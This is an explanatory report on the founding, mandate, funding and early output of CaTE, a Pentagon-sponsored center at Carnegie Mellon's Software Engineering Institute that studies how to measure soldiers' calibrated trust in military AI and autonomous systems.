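# The Founding of the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

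## Why the Pentagon wanted to measure trust in AI before 2023

The US Department of Defense (DoD) and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023. CaTE's researchers develop ways to test whether military AI systems deserve trust and whether their users trust them the right amount.

Testers can count how often a detector finds a vehicle, but that count does not show whether a soldier will believe the detector when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. In 2012, advisers to the Pentagon asked for a way to measure users' trust. By 2023, the department had several policies related to trust but no agreed measure of it.

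### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

In this field, trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake. Trustworthiness is the extent to which the system will do its job safely in a given setting. People can trust a bad machine or refuse a good one, so a commander who tests only the machine or surveys only its users will learn little about the other.

The standard account of how trust should match an automated system's capabilities is *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review article by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. It begins with accidents in which people trusted automation too much. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course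 for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake, rejecting automatic controllers and losing much of their potential benefit.

Lee and See's remedy was appropriate reliance rather than more trust. They used "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do in the situation at hand. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads people to rely on the system when they should not. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of those capabilities and leads people to ignore help they could have used.

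Suppose an operator, working alone, judges 75 of every 100 alerts correctly, while a detector gets 90 of 100 right in open ground and 60 of 100 right in woodland. The operator would make 15 fewer correct judgments per 100 alerts by ignoring the detector in open ground or by following it in woodland. Calibration here means relying on the detector in open ground but not in woodland.

Suppose the operator faces 100 alerts in each setting. Always obeying the detector yields 150 correct judgments out of 200, and so does never obeying it. Switching at the tree line yields 165. The detector's average accuracy across the two settings is 75 percent, the same as the operator's, so a user who knew only that average would have no reason to prefer either policy or to switch between them. A single rating of "how much do you trust this detector?" would also miss the difference between the settings. This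 operator needs what Lee and See call specificity, which is trust that is tied to particular functions of a system and changes with conditions. They add a related quality, resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

The example simplifies the problem by assuming the operator already knows the figures of 90 and 60. In the field, someone must first measure those figures in each kind of terrain, then check whether the operator's reliance matches them.

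Measuring the human side is also difficult. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. Whether trust leads to reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence, and having enough time to switch the automation on. A questionnaire about trust and a log of button presses can therefore give different results even when both are accurate. People who are inclined to trust automation also do not necessarily trust it too much. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures in one test condition, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent.

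Testers also need a definition of trustworthiness that they can use. David Tate, an analyst at the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, wrote one for the Pentagon's research and engineering office in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021). He defines a system as trustworthy to the extent that, when used correctly, it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things. He adds that the people who work with the system must dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom fails that condition, however good its software. Tate also points to older software for reading medical images, which helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs in clinics without raising detection rates.

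If a system's trustworthiness depends partly on people using it correctly, as Tate's condition implies, then it also depends partly on how well the operator's trust is calibrated. Testers therefore cannot finish evaluating the machine before they consider the operator.

Tate was impatient with talk of "building in" trust at the design stage, because different people need different things. An operator needs to rely on the system appropriately, which depends on training, familiarity and the interface as well as the machine. A commander who must authorize its use needs assurance, meaning evidence and argument that justify confidence in the system beforehand. Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks that a system passes before and during use, is meant to produce that evidence. Tate compared the state of machine learning with early civil engineering, when it was often easier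 to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear.

### How trust entered defense policy

From their first studies of autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's advisers worried about soldiers' trust, according to *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an account by Army researchers who work with CaTE. These studies came from the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the secretary of defense independent, nonbinding advice.

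In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force examined the drones and ground robots that the Pentagon had rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan. No unmanned, autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before being fielded, and troops often first learned to use these systems in combat. The task force concluded that commanders and operators did not trust the autonomous functions to work as intended in all situations. It recommended a research program on testing, whose topics included methods and metrics "for measuring the user's trust in the system".

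That is close to a description of CaTE's later work, but the task force only identified the metric as something to look for and did not propose one. It also tended to treat the problem as too little trust. It recommended training that would "explicitly build trust" in autonomous systems, which is good advice when people aren't using a reliable system but would not help a crew that already trusts its equipment too much, like the one on the Royal Majesty.

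By 2016, the Defense Science Board was discussing trust in terms of calibration. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy*, co-chaired by the SEI's director, Paul Nielsen, called trust "core" to the wider adoption of autonomy and warned that both over-trust and under-trust would lead to misapplication. Its list of barriers is more specific than anything in the 2012 report. A machine may sense different things from its human teammates and reach conclusions by a different route. It may not detect that it is operating outside the conditions its designers assumed. If it learns in use, the tests it passed earlier will no longer cover its behavior. Human and machine may also pursue different goals, as in some airliner accidents of the 1990s, when the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was trying to abort the landing.

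The board wanted systems that let people in the field tell whether the machine was still within its "envelope of competence". In the invented example, the machine would give a warning at the tree line. The board also wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life. Its chapter on trust has no scale that a program manager could use to show that a unit's trust was well calibrated, or better calibrated this year than last.

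Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, issued a memo on responsible AI in May 2021, and a working council followed it in June 2022 with the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway. The strategy has six tenets, one of which is "Warfighter Trust" (Edwards 2022, *Pentagon Launches Strategy for Responsible AI Implementation*). That tenet, which Mezzacappa and colleagues quote, calls for education and training and for a testing framework that combines real-time monitoring, "algorithm confidence metrics" and user feedback.

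Monitoring and confidence metrics measure the machine. Only user feedback concerns the person using it, and the tenet does not specify what to ask users or which answers would be good. Its stated aim is to "ensure warfighter trust", which, read literally, could be met by soldiers trusting their equipment unquestioningly. Because the same sentence also calls for trustworthy systems, the council seems to have wanted both and left others to work out how to match trust to trustworthiness.

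Weapons came under stricter rules in Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which the department first issued in November 2012. The directive distinguishes weapons that engage only targets a human operator has selected, weapons that act under human supervision, and weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without human intervention. According to the Defense Science Board's summary, it bans none of these. It requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, extensive testing before fielding, and a much more rigorous review for lethal autonomous weapons. The January 2023 revision kept the requirements for human judgment and testing.

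Calibration matters most for human judgment, but the directive sets no measure for that judgment. An operator who overtrusts a targeting aid may approve every target it proposes, remaining in the loop with full authority to refuse but without contributing any judgment.

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined the Air Force's position in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). It found that the Pentagon's operational test office had not yet published formal, department-wide guidance on testing AI and was still analyzing how to evaluate users' trust. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is also charged with testing AI, had begun to produce playbooks and frameworks, and the committee advised the Air Force to consider using those in the meantime. The committee also recommended Tate's definitions.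 It preferred the term "justified confidence" to "trust", because testers of traditional hardware had tended to treat trust as a yes-or-no matter. Until users had more experience with smart machines, the committee wrote, they would risk placing too much or too little confidence in them.

At the Sea-Air-Space conference in 2023, Matt Turek said that the "foundational science" of how to measure and evaluate AI systems was partly missing, and that policymakers could not simply demand a certain "trust score" for a certain domain. Turek was deputy director of the information office at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and GovCIO Media reported his remarks in *Pentagon Needs Trustworthy AI to Support Warfighters*. He doubted that industry would fill the gap. Companies have masses of data and do not focus on life-and-death problems, he said, while the Defense Department often cares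 most about unusual events, for which little training data exists.

### The two founders

CaTE's two founders already had a working relationship. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, or OUSD(R&E), sponsors the SEI and runs the Pentagon's research and technology policy.

The SEI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a nonprofit body that works for a government sponsor under a long-term contract. Federal procurement rules allow an agency to sponsor an FFRDC when the agency has a long-term research need that its own staff and ordinary contractors can't meet as well. The sponsor can give the center's staff more access to sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data than an ordinary contractor would get. In return, the center must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private firms.

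This arrangement suits AI testing because the SEI has no detector to sell. A company that has built one will hesitate to open its data to a rival, and a buyer will discount the seller's own test results. The SEI's independence is limited, though, because the Pentagon is both its sponsor and the customer for its findings. The institute also had practical experience in military testing. *Carnegie Mellon University Software Engineering Institute*, a page from the Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment within OUSD(R&E), describes SEI engineers building prototype tools that help the operational test office look for vulnerabilities in critical software.

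The SEI, founded in 1984, originally worked on software. In 1988 it formed a Computer Emergency Response Team in response to the Morris worm, a program that had spread across the early internet. It took up AI engineering much later, according to the history in *SEI Overview* (Sherman, 2023). AI engineering means the processes and tools that turn an AI model into a system people can operate and maintain.

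In October 2020 the SEI announced that it would lead a national initiative in AI engineering for defense and national security, with funding and guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to the announcement, published in AIwire as *Carnegie Mellon’s Software Engineering Institute to Lead National AI Engineering Initiative* (2020), the initiative was needed because agencies were deploying AI quickly and the results were often hard to replicate, verify and validate. The initiative was to produce a multi-year research roadmap, tools and practices. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, expected the work to help create a framework for testing AI.

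The SEI organized the field under three headings: scalable AI, robust and secure AI, and human-centered AI. By July 2023, Sherman was listing two subjects under these headings that CaTE would need. Testing and evaluation of AI systems came under "robust and secure", and human-machine teaming, in which people and automated systems share a task with set roles, came under "human-centered". The SEI had also presented the Responsible AI strategy in its slides *DoD RAI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), which describe responsible AI as "a journey to trust".

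All this made the SEI a strong candidate, but not the only one. The Institute for Defense Analyses runs three FFRDCs, and Tate wrote his definitions there for the same part of the Pentagon two years before CaTE began.

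## The launch in 2023 and what the center was asked to do

On August 28, 2023, Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous systems, including uncrewed aircraft and underwater drones, within two years to counter China's military buildup. The next day, Kimberly Sablon, principal director for trusted AI and autonomy in OUSD(R&E), described a new center that would work out how to tell whether such systems deserve trust. She was speaking at a conference of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade group. Her fullest account of the center appeared in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*. Her office would sponsor CaTE and the SEI would coordinate it, as part of what she called a consortium with room for industry.

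The Pentagon presented the center as a pilot with about $20 million, to start before the fiscal year ended on September 30. GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* also called it a pilot. Sablon expected the work to continue through fiscal year 2024 and hoped to sustain it in the 2025 budget. She does not mention Replicator in her quoted remarks, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon created the center for it. But Replicator's deadline was August 2025, so its drones could reach units before CaTE had a tested method for judging them.

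No exact launch date is public. On September 12, Sablon spoke to contractors at a forum, and ExecutiveBiz's *DOD Working to Ready AI for ‘Complexity’ of Weapon Systems* described CaTE as "recently stood up". According to SERC's *AI4SE 2023 Report*, she gave a keynote at a systems engineering workshop in Washington on September 27. Her slides, *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, list CaTE among several projects that her office was still "standing up" and would expand "as funding allows". They also divide CaTE into a calibrated trust center at the SEI and an academic center for testing autonomous systems.

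Carnegie Mellon published its own announcement, *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, on April 30, 2024, about seven months after the planned start. The university dated the launch to 2023 and called the work a "multiyear project". It did not use the word "pilot" or mention a separate academic test center. It also called CaTE the first such hub led by a nongovernmental organization, which is technically accurate, although the Pentagon sponsors the SEI.

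### The five tasks

Sablon's September slides divide the center's mandate into four boxes, the first of which contains two tasks that are easier to judge separately. Her slides for the next year's NDIA conference, *Cognitive Autonomy*, repeat the four boxes almost word for word. Neither she nor Carnegie Mellon published a standard for judging when any task was complete, so readers have to infer one from each task's purpose.

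CaTE's first task was to develop standard methods for providing evidence for assurance. Tate had already said that such evidence should support an assurance case, a set of explicit arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. For the invented detector, one claim might be that it gets at least 85 of every 100 alerts right in open ground. Test logs would supply the evidence, but someone would still have to argue that the test range resembles the ground where the unit will fight. CaTE could consider this task complete when a program office could apply its method to a system that the center's researchers had never seen, and a second test team reached the same verdict from the same data.

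Because a research center cannot impose the standards it publishes, someone else would have to make program offices use the method. Sablon told DefenseScoop that she had been working closely with the CDAO and saw an opportunity for that office "to really take this to the next level".

Tate and Carnegie Mellon seem to disagree about how much of this already existed, but both can be right. In 2021 Tate urged the Pentagon to start using the methods and standards it had. He noted that international standards bodies had adopted assurance cases and that developers could already get software for building them. In 2024 Carnegie Mellon said that there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust. The existing standards show how to set out an argument about a machine. An argument that also covers the operator needs evidence that the operator relies on the machine at the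 right times, and there was no agreed way to collect that evidence.

The second task was to collect it, which required measures of calibrated trust. Suppose two operators of the invented detector each follow it on half of their 200 alerts. One follows it on every alert in open ground and none in woodland, and makes 165 correct judgments, as before. The other follows it on a random half of the alerts in each setting and can expect to make about 150. Both rely on the detector equally often, and they might well give the same answers to a general question about trust. A usable measure must distinguish between such operators, even when different testers apply it to different soldiers.

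Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, counted more than 60 trust surveys for automation, robots and computers, which varied widely in reliability and validity. Some measure only whether a person trusts the system, while others measure separate parts of trust to find out why. Long surveys yield more data but tire people, so a short one is better suited to a soldier in the middle of a task. Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with behavioral and physiological measures, to check whether people who report trusting a system also act as if they do. By that standard, CaTE could not have completed its second task with a questionnaire alone, even a well-validated one.

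The third task was experiments with service members. Sablon wanted to start by "qualitatively pulling data from tabletop exercises", in which soldiers talk or play through a mission, and to use the results to shape simulations and later work. In Carnegie Mellon's announcement she extended this to "live, virtual and constructive environments". In military terms, live trials use real people and real equipment, virtual trials put real people in a simulator, and constructive trials simulate the people as well. Mezzacappa and colleagues report that Army researchers later progressed from tabletop exercises to live fire.

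According to the slides, the purpose of the exercises is to derive "trust and performance requirements", so they should produce requirements that a developer has to meet, such as a warning when the detector enters woodland. The sequence also depends on soldiers relying on a simulated weapon much as they rely on a real one, an assumption the center could test. If they don't, the early simulated stages will produce the wrong requirements.

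The fourth task, ethics and security "by design", is the hardest to pin down. The security half is fairly concrete. The slides call for a development pipeline that resists accidental bias and enemy tampering, and red teams, testers who play the attacker, can try to corrupt the training data or fool the finished model. The ethics half depends on the phrase "operationalizing value alignment", which Sablon used in August and again in September. Value alignment usually means making a system's behavior fit human values, but she did not specify which values, or what behavior would show that a system had them. To finish this task, CaTE would need to turn each principle into a design rule that an inspector could check. *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (2025), later guidance for developers by Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, covers one early stage of design, preparing the data.

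The last task was education. Sablon said that responsible use of AI required "a cultural change", and she wanted degree programs or professional certificates in testing it. Her office was talking to nearby universities and planned a broad agency announcement, an open call for research proposals. Certified testers who could tell a sound trust measure from a poor one would be a better sign of success than enrollment numbers. The University of Maryland's *New Initiatives Push Toward Safe & Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a graduate program of roughly this kind, in testing autonomy. The Office of Naval Research, rather than CaTE's sponsor, provided the grant for it.

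### Researchers, testers and buyers

Sablon wanted one effort to include the people who invent and test these systems and the acquisition staff who buy them. She told DefenseScoop that this was the way to get "to the heart of some of the V&V challenges", meaning verification and validation. She did not explain in her published remarks how this would help, but the testing literature suggests one way.

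Razin and Alexander observe that testers rarely have access to an AI system's code and model parameters, although measuring trustworthiness may require both, along with instruments inside the system to record what it does. A tester cannot add these to a finished product that belongs to someone else. An acquisition officer can require them in the contract, but only if a tester has explained in time what to ask for. Researchers are also involved because many faults in how people and machines work together begin in early design. Tate warned that changes to training or the user interface after deployment generally cannot fix them. If testers first see the detector when it is complete, they may discover too late for an affordable fix that operators misread it in woodland.

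The center's work was meant to give companies known standards to meet. "We've got to have standards by which industry can adhere," Sablon said, so that companies and the department would work from common frameworks. A company that knows what evidence is required can collect it during development instead of guessing what each program office will accept. If the Army and the Navy accept the same evidence, the company may only have to collect it once. Sablon was still asking to be "lockstep with industry" at the 2024 NDIA conference, according to OUSD(R&E)'s *The Importance of AI* (2024).

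The military services had not promised to go along with this. At the September 2023 workshop where Sablon gave her keynote, Jennifer Swanson, the Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, said there was no plan to force vendors to use a specific testing pipeline, according to SERC. The two positions are compatible, because vendors could choose their own tools and still deliver evidence in a common form. But a voluntary standard offers companies less certainty than Sablon implied.

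Letting vendors help write the standard also carries a risk. Vendors generally gain when customers trust their products more, as Razin and Alexander point out, but a tester should want trust to fall when a product is poor. An independent coordinator such as the SEI offers some protection if it has the final say over the measures.

### Objections from Tate and from Razin and Alexander

Tate's argument against "building in" trust bears directly on the center's mandate. He argued that there is more than one kind of trust, and that each takes deliberate work beyond design and testing. One of his examples is the Boeing 737 Max's return to service with American Airlines. The airline publicized that its president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This was irrelevant to regulators but might well have reassured passengers.

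Part of this objection is met by the mandate, which treats the commander's need for assurance and the operator's need for calibrated trust as separate tasks. According to the September slides, CaTE's approach also "must include warfighter training", so Sablon was not relying on design alone. The objection largely does not apply to ethics and security by design either, since resistance to tampering is a property of the machine that engineers can build in.

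Other wording in the slides raises this problem directly. They describe CaTE as a way of "developing trust with the operator during design and testing", which might lead a designer to count rising trust as success. Tate wrote that designers had no method for producing the right trust in advance, and he expected a good deal of trial and error with users. CaTE's experiments could provide that if their results reached designers early enough to change the system. The mandate also does not cover everyone whose trust is at stake. Tate lists Congress and the public as separate audiences with separate needs, and the department's Responsible AI strategy sought the trust of the American people as well as of soldiers. Sablon hoped that CaTE would "operationalize responsible AI", but its tasks deal with the people who build, test, buy and use the systems, which seems a sensible limit for a testing center.

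Razin and Alexander published their argument in March 2024, between Sablon's remarks and Carnegie Mellon's announcement. Razin worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, like Tate, and Alexander at the Pentagon's operational test office. They say that testers have to assess trust more than once and cannot separate it from the people who do the trusting.

Razin and Alexander's main case is the Patriot missile defense system. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries intercepted all nine ballistic missiles they engaged. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three airmen. Testing before the war had included hundreds of simulated aircraft trajectories, but friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the war, many with features the tests had lacked. The operators had the time and means to stop both engagements. Razin and Alexander write that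 the operators failed to do so because their training had taught them to trust the system rather than question it when it reported something unusual.

CaTE's mandate meets the demand for real users well, because soldiers take part in design, experiments and training, and the measures concern people and machines together. The Patriot case casts doubt on Sablon's explanation to DefenseScoop that trust "happens naturally when warfighters are training together". Patriot crews also trained, and they came away trusting the system too much. Training improves calibration only if it shows soldiers where the system fails, so CaTE's experiments would have to include deliberate failures.

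The demand for repeated testing fares worse. An AI system can change through updates as well as by learning in use, which the Defense Science Board had warned about in 2016. It can also lose accuracy as conditions become less like those in its training data. Suppose an update raises the detector's accuracy in woodland from 60 to 85 of every 100 alerts. An operator who still ignores it there because of the earlier tests now makes ten fewer correct judgments per 100 than by relying on it. People can also keep trusting a system after the evidence no longer supports that trust. Razin and Alexander cite research on simulated emergencies in which people followed guide robots out of buildings after seeing the robots make serious mistakes.

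They therefore ask for monitoring of both trust and trustworthiness to continue after fielding. Carnegie Mellon described CaTE's purpose as helping to ensure that systems are trustworthy "before being fielded". Sablon's slides call for adversarial testing throughout a system's life, but that testing concerns attacks on the machine. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also calls for iterative evaluation of systems as their capabilities grow. None of CaTE's five tasks includes returning to a unit a year after delivery to check whether its soldiers still trust the system the right amount.

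## Who leads the center and how it is paid for, 2023 to 2026

OUSD(R&E) started CaTE with about $20 million. The official responsible for the center had left the Pentagon by May 2025, and it is unclear from public information whether anyone still funds it.

### Sponsor, coordinator and partners

Sablon was the responsible official on the government side. She worked in the office of the assistant secretary of defense for critical technologies, according to the Systems Engineering Research Center's *Biography* (2025). That office is part of OUSD(R&E), so an assistant secretary ranked between her and the under secretary.

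The SEI does not appear to have publicly named a head of CaTE. In 2023 DefenseScoop described the SEI's job as coordinating the center, while Carnegie Mellon University wrote in 2024 that SEI researchers would "lead the initiative". Paul Nielsen, who spoke for the SEI in Carnegie Mellon's announcement, directs the whole institute. Carol Smith works on the closest subject, as leader of the Trust Lab in the SEI's AI Division. The IA Conference, a conference for information architects, introduces her by that title in *Carol J. Smith* and does not call her the head of CaTE.

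The partners are harder to identify. Sablon spoke of a consortium, and Carnegie Mellon promised work with all the military branches and with partners in industry and academia, but neither published a list of members. The best-documented partner is the Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory. Mezzacappa and colleagues report that it took on the job of developing standards for measuring trust in AI-enabled weapons. It is unclear which companies, if any, joined.

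Carnegie Mellon's claim that CaTE was the first such hub under a nongovernmental organization rests on the SEI's staff being university employees, not civil servants. Carnegie Mellon did not identify the earlier hubs. It may have meant the five pilot "AI hubs" for sonar, signals intelligence, maneuver and other subjects on Sablon's September 2023 slides. If government laboratories ran those hubs, CaTE would have been the first run by a university institute, but Sablon did not list who ran them.

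It is unclear what became of CaTE's second part, which the same slides call the "Academic Autonomous Systems Test & Evaluation Center". By April 2024, Carnegie Mellon was describing CaTE as a single center with academic partners. Sablon's office may never have found the money for a second center, or may have supported similar work under another name.

### The first $20 million

DefenseScoop reported the $20 million without a breakdown. The money could have been for the SEI alone, or also for the Army laboratory and the planned academic center.

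CaTE's initial funding may have come from the fiscal 2023 budget, since its launch was due just before that fiscal year ended. Congress normally gives the Pentagon two years to commit research money, so Sablon's office could have used fiscal 2023 funds for contracts signed as late as September 2024. If it did, CaTE began on money the office already had and would have needed a new source afterwards. That would fit Sablon's hope of sustaining the center "in the '25 budgets".

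Carnegie Mellon runs the SEI under one umbrella contract with the Department of Defense. In July 2023 this was contract FA8702-15-D-0002, which Sherman cites in his overview of the institute. In federal contract numbers, the "15" stands for fiscal year 2015 and the "D" for indefinite delivery. Such a contract sets the terms under which agencies can place orders, and most of the money comes with those orders.

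Some of that money comes from two lines in the defense budget, called program elements, that carry the SEI's name and make up its core funding. Program element 0602751D8Z funds applied research, which develops and evaluates software concepts that could improve future defense systems, according to HigherGov's *Software Engineering Institute (SEI) Applied Research*. Program element 0603781D8Z funds advanced technology development, a later stage in which researchers typically build and test prototypes. The SEI also receives project money, which a sponsor pays for a particular piece of work.

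The core figures below are in millions of dollars and come from two Department of Defense budget books, *Exhibit R-1 FY 2025 President's Budget* (2024) and *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025). Totals may differ slightly from the sums of the rounded figures.

| Fiscal year | Applied research (0602751D8Z) | Advanced technology (0603781D8Z) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, actual | 9.8 | 11.9 | 21.7 |
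| 2024, actual | 10.5 | 15.7 | 26.3 |
| 2025, enacted | 11.3 | 17.0 | 28.3 |
| 2026, requested | 8.9 | 13.0 | 21.9 |

CaTE's $20 million was almost as much as the SEI's core funding in fiscal 2023, and about 42 percent of its core funding for fiscal 2023 and 2024 combined.

The core lines probably did not supply most of CaTE's money. They grew by $4.6 million between 2023 and 2024, so even if CaTE had received the whole increase, more than three-quarters of its money would have had to come from elsewhere or from deep cuts to the institute's other research. Project money from Sablon's office is a likelier source.

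The 2025 budget does not show whether her hope came true. Congress gave the two lines exactly what the department had requested, $2 million more than in 2024. That increase was far too small to cover another $20 million, but the department could still have paid for CaTE from a different line, or from the core lines at the expense of other work.

The budget books give only one total for each line, so they would not show the funding for a center within it separately. More detailed budget documents might not either. In the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), the summary table for the advanced technology line lists only one project, named after the SEI.

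For fiscal 2026 the department requested 23 percent less for the two lines than Congress had enacted for 2025. The $13.0 million requested for advanced technology was less than the $13.7 million the line had received ten years earlier, even before adjusting for inflation. In the same budget, the department proposed cutting the research line for Lincoln Laboratory, an FFRDC run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, from $47.5 million to $11.5 million, so the smaller request for the two lines does not show that the department judged CaTE poorly.

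The Pentagon still sought more money for research on testing in general. It requested $1.1 billion for its test and evaluation science line, up from $306 million in 2025, and another $550 million for the line through a separate budget bill. Those totals do not show how much of the money, if any, was for testing AI.

### The 2025 contract renewal

In June 2025 the Pentagon renewed Carnegie Mellon's contract to run the SEI for five years, at a reported value of $1.5 billion. Defense Daily's *Carnegie Mellon Receives $2.7 Billion Extension From DoD* describes a five-year extension worth up to $2.7 billion, but it may concern an earlier renewal.

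Neither sum is money for CaTE specifically. The contract covers all of the institute's work, including its large cybersecurity program, and its stated value is better read as a limit on what agencies can order than as money the institute already has.

If agencies ordered the full $1.5 billion under the renewal in equal yearly amounts, the SEI would receive $300 million a year, more than ten times its core funding in 2025. Most of its income would then have to come from projects. The renewal allows the SEI to continue hosting CaTE, but agencies still have to order the center's work, and a project can end when its sponsor stops paying, even if the umbrella contract has years left.

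### Changes at the Pentagon in 2025 and 2026

Sablon was still in her post in August 2024, when OUSD(R&E) reported her conference remarks on assurance. On May 14, 2025, Riverside Research (2025), a national security nonprofit, announced that she had joined it as chief technology officer. It is unclear who, if anyone, took over her responsibility for CaTE. The SEI had not publicly named a head of the center, so after she left, no individual was known to be responsible for it.

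The Pentagon then dropped trusted AI and autonomy, the area Sablon had directed, from its list of critical technology areas. Emil Michael, who became under secretary for research and engineering in May 2025, cut the list from 14 areas to six that November. The new list has "applied artificial intelligence" instead, alongside areas such as hypersonics and directed energy.

Michael gave speed as the reason. "The warfighter is not asking for results tomorrow; they need them today," he said, according to Lopez (2025) in *War Department narrows technology development focus to half dozen areas*. In January 2026 his office, now called the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, named an official for each area to run "sprints," according to its *Senior Officials Announced for the War Department's Six CTAs* (2026).

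A multiyear project on measuring trust is an awkward fit for a program run in sprints, but anyone who fields AI quickly needs to know whether soldiers will use it properly. An applied AI program could pay for that work even without "trusted" in its name.

The official who now runs applied AI also runs the CDAO, which Sablon had seen as a possible successor to CaTE. The CDAO had not publicly committed to taking over the center or its costs.

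In 2023, the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, outside Sablon's chain of command. The department moved it into OUSD(R&E) in 2025, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Some analysts warned that the move could bury the Pentagon's AI efforts inside a larger organization. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network that the office could now move much more quickly, though his position made him unlikely to criticize the change.

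The merger made a handover of CaTE's work easier because the sponsor and the possible successor now answer to the same under secretary, who could transfer the work without negotiating with another part of the Pentagon.

The CDAO's leadership also changed. Its chief, Douglas Matty, left in December 2025 to work on the Golden Dome missile defense program, and Mapes filled in, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025). Cameron Stanley took over in January 2026. About two weeks later, Michael also put him in charge of applied AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO picks six defense tech vets to lead critical technology areas* (2026). Stanley still headed the CDAO on May 14, 2026, when he submitted his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) to a House subcommittee.

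Stanley therefore holds both of the jobs from which an official could most naturally adopt CaTE, but has shown no public sign of having adopted it.

The clearest evidence that the center kept working after its first funding period is its publications. According to an online research log, *CaTE Guidebook for TEVV of LAWS* (2026), the SEI issued a CaTE guidebook on testing lethal autonomous weapons on April 11, 2025, written by Mellinger, Brooks and two colleagues. Fiscal 2024 had ended six months earlier. The publication date doesn't show whether the money lasted longer than Sablon had outlined, more arrived, or the four were finishing work that the SEI had already paid for.

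The sponsor's website is even less informative. A May 2026 site map from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering has no page or news item with CaTE in its title. This doesn't show that the center has closed, because the map has no such item from 2023 or 2024 either, when the center was certainly active. The map still includes a page about the SEI's work for the Pentagon's developmental testers, but that work began separately from CaTE and could continue without it.

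## What the center and its partners have produced

CaTE's known output consists mainly of three publications from 2025: a study of soldiers' trust in armed drones and robots, a guidebook on autonomous weapons, and guidance on preparing data for AI systems. The soldier study comes closest to addressing the measurement problem that led the Pentagon to create the center. It produced a new trust questionnaire, but the researchers doubted that this version measured trust cleanly.

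### The Army's study of soldiers' trust

The Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory, part of the Army's Armaments Center at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, ran the study. Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six kinds of event.

| Event | Soldiers | Equipment | When soldiers answered trust questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Imagined armed drones and four-legged robots | After each scenario |
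| Drone demonstration | 10 | Four drone capabilities | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Simulated armed drone and four-legged robot | After using them |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Several vendors' systems, including an armed drone | Before and after training, after platoon missions, after company missions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Four-legged robot and AI mission planners | Before and after training, after the exercises |
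| Live fire, drone | 18 | Drone dropping training rounds | Before and after training, after hands-on use |
| Live fire, robot | 6 | Four-legged robot firing live rounds | Before and after training, after hands-on use |

In an online abstract, Mezzacappa and colleagues give the total as "over 80". The abstract probably describes an earlier stage of the study, because it leaves out the drone demonstration and the live fire, and the other four events had a combined 80 participants.

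At the tabletop exercise, a retired general led 13 soldiers through two missions, an attack and the seizure of a foothold. They played each mission with three sets of equipment: one with no robots, one with four armed robots and five armed drones that the Army might have by 2030, and one with eight robots and ten drones for 2040. Soldiers in such an exercise can say what they would want from a robot, but they cannot find out where it fails.

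The force-on-force exercise was part of an annual Army event where soldiers try out vendors' systems. It ran for three weeks, by day and by night, with simulated munitions. Eleven members of one platoon trained with an armed drone, used it, and answered the questionnaire four times. Repeating the questionnaire can show whether soldiers' trust rises and falls with what they see the drone do, but eleven people are too few for firm conclusions.

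Sablon had expected tabletop exercises to shape the simulations. The Army researchers took the terrain and scenarios for their virtual environment from the tabletop exercise, and added errors that operators and machines had made in that exercise and in the force-on-force exercise in the field. Using the same terrain, controllers and systems makes it easier to check whether soldiers rely on a simulated weapon as they do on a real one.

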